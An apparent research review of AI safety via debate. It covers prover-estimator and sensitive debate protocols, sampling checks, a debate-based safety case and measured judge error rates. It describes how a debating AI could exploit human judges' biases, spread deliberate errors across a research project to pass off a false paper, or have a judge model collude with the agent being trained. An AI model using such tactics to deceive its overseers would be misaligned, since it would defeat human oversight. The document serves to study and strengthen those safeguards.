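Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that people judge. They leave open whether people can recognise independent evidence. A mistake in the one assumption shared by the ten safety reports could invalidate all ten, yet together they would seem to make a stable argument, since any one of them could fail without changing the verdict.

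*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) puts the same condition into the rules. Alice divides her claim into parts and gives an answer for each. Bob wins at once if he shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a part to examine further. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her when most do not, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong, and Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a wrong one by picking at random. If she says that exactly 50 support her, only one answer might be wrong and Bob might have to check all 50, so the rules don't let her argue that way.

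With three levels and a ρ of 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. About 290 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching it, whereas checking every part would take roughly 970,000 judgements. The result holds for each question separately, while prover-estimator debate gives its guarantee against false claims only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, with access to people's answers but not to how they reach them.

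Both sets of proofs treat the human's answer to the final question as correct by definition. They show that an argument can still hold when some of its parts are wrong. But if the reviewer is wrong about the one paper that Bob sends for checking, Bob loses a debate he should have won.

In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Charlie Steiner described how Alice could exploit a bias in human judgement. Suppose people tend to believe claims that sound positive and doubt those that sound negative. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so she can lead the debate to wording that favours her. If Bob predicts the biased answer, she can catch him contradicting his earlier estimates, and if he gives the true one, the judge will disagree with him. Irving agreed that this kind of bias could make even the full, slow procedure unsafe, and called it a big issue. The paper's 2026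 revision still lists protection against systematic human error as future work.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) comes closer to Irving's assumption while using only one AI. It considers procedures whose result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The AI commits to a full record of questions and answers, and the overseer checks a random sample. If ε is 1% and more than 1% of the recorded answers differ from what the overseer would say, about 460 checks would give a 99% chance of finding a discrepancy. The same 1% must cover the overseer's own mistakes, since a check only compares the record with the overseer's opinion. Because ε applies to the questions that the procedure asks, accuracy on natural questions would not be enough.

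Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making procedures more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. A vote would not correct mistakes that most of them share.

### Human error in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Shortly before Irving's post, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) set out what a company would have to show before relying on a debate-trained AI agent for internal research.

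The sketch relies on AI models that imitate human judges, so people must not be systematically wrong too often, and the models must not systematically misrepresent what people would say. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are known. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is unclear how low the error rate must be. A model of the judge might also misrepresent people deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

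Since nobody knows where human judgement fails, they treat every remaining error as if a hostile agent had chosen it to do as much damage as possible. They then argue that a few such errors would not be enough for the agent to succeed. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in a research project and would need ten bad ones to produce a convincing but false paper. An error rate of 0.1% allows two bad actions per project on average, but a rate of 1% allows 20.

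An agent that averages two errors per project could make ten in one project and none in four others. Buhl and colleagues therefore want to reset the agent and its data centre after each project, so that it can't coordinate its errors across projects. They would also use a paper only if it passed several separate debates. That helps against occasional mistakes, but a false claim that always fools the judges could pass every debate.

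The sketch applies only where a few mistakes can't cause great harm. It also excludes questions that involve value judgements, partly to avoid subjects on which people are more biased. The reviewer's final decision meets neither condition, because one wrong approval could release a dangerous model, and deciding how much risk is acceptable involves values. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the approach to such decisions, for instance by having an agent propose many actions that are debated before it carries any out. But they do not think a strong safety case is possible with current techniques. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are probably biased, which is similar to Bob's power to reject answers.

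### Measuring judges' errors

Researchers can at least measure how often judges are wrong in debates about questions with known answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares people with AI models as judges of debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Hearing a debate helped people correct their judgements, but its effect on AI judges varied. In one version, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance. Even at 90.40% accuracy, the error rate is nearly 10%, about 100 times the 0.1% in the examples above. The difference between people and AI judges is also a reason for caution about safety cases that use AI models in place of people.

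Beth Barnes's earlier experiments with human debaters had run into obfuscated arguments. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she preferred to test whether debate with well-informed, well-trained judges gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin. A method that raises accuracy from 70% to 75% may be a statistically significant improvement and still be far from satisfying claim G.

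Researchers have some of the materials for stricter tests. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides long solutions in which experts have marked the errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects whose results appeared too late to be in a model's training data. Judging these projects would be closer to the safety reviewer's work. *Can we trust the judge* proposes using signal detection theory to model how people judge debates, which could separate a judge's sensitivity from their criterion.

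Researchers could test the problem of induced questions directly by measuring how often people err on the questions that debaters ask, then training the debaters to win and measuring again on the questions they ask afterwards. Experts would have to know the answers to both sets. Researchers could use a new group of judges for the second measurement to see whether the questions had become harder to judge. They could also bring back the original judges and compare the two groups to see whether exposure had made the original judges worse.
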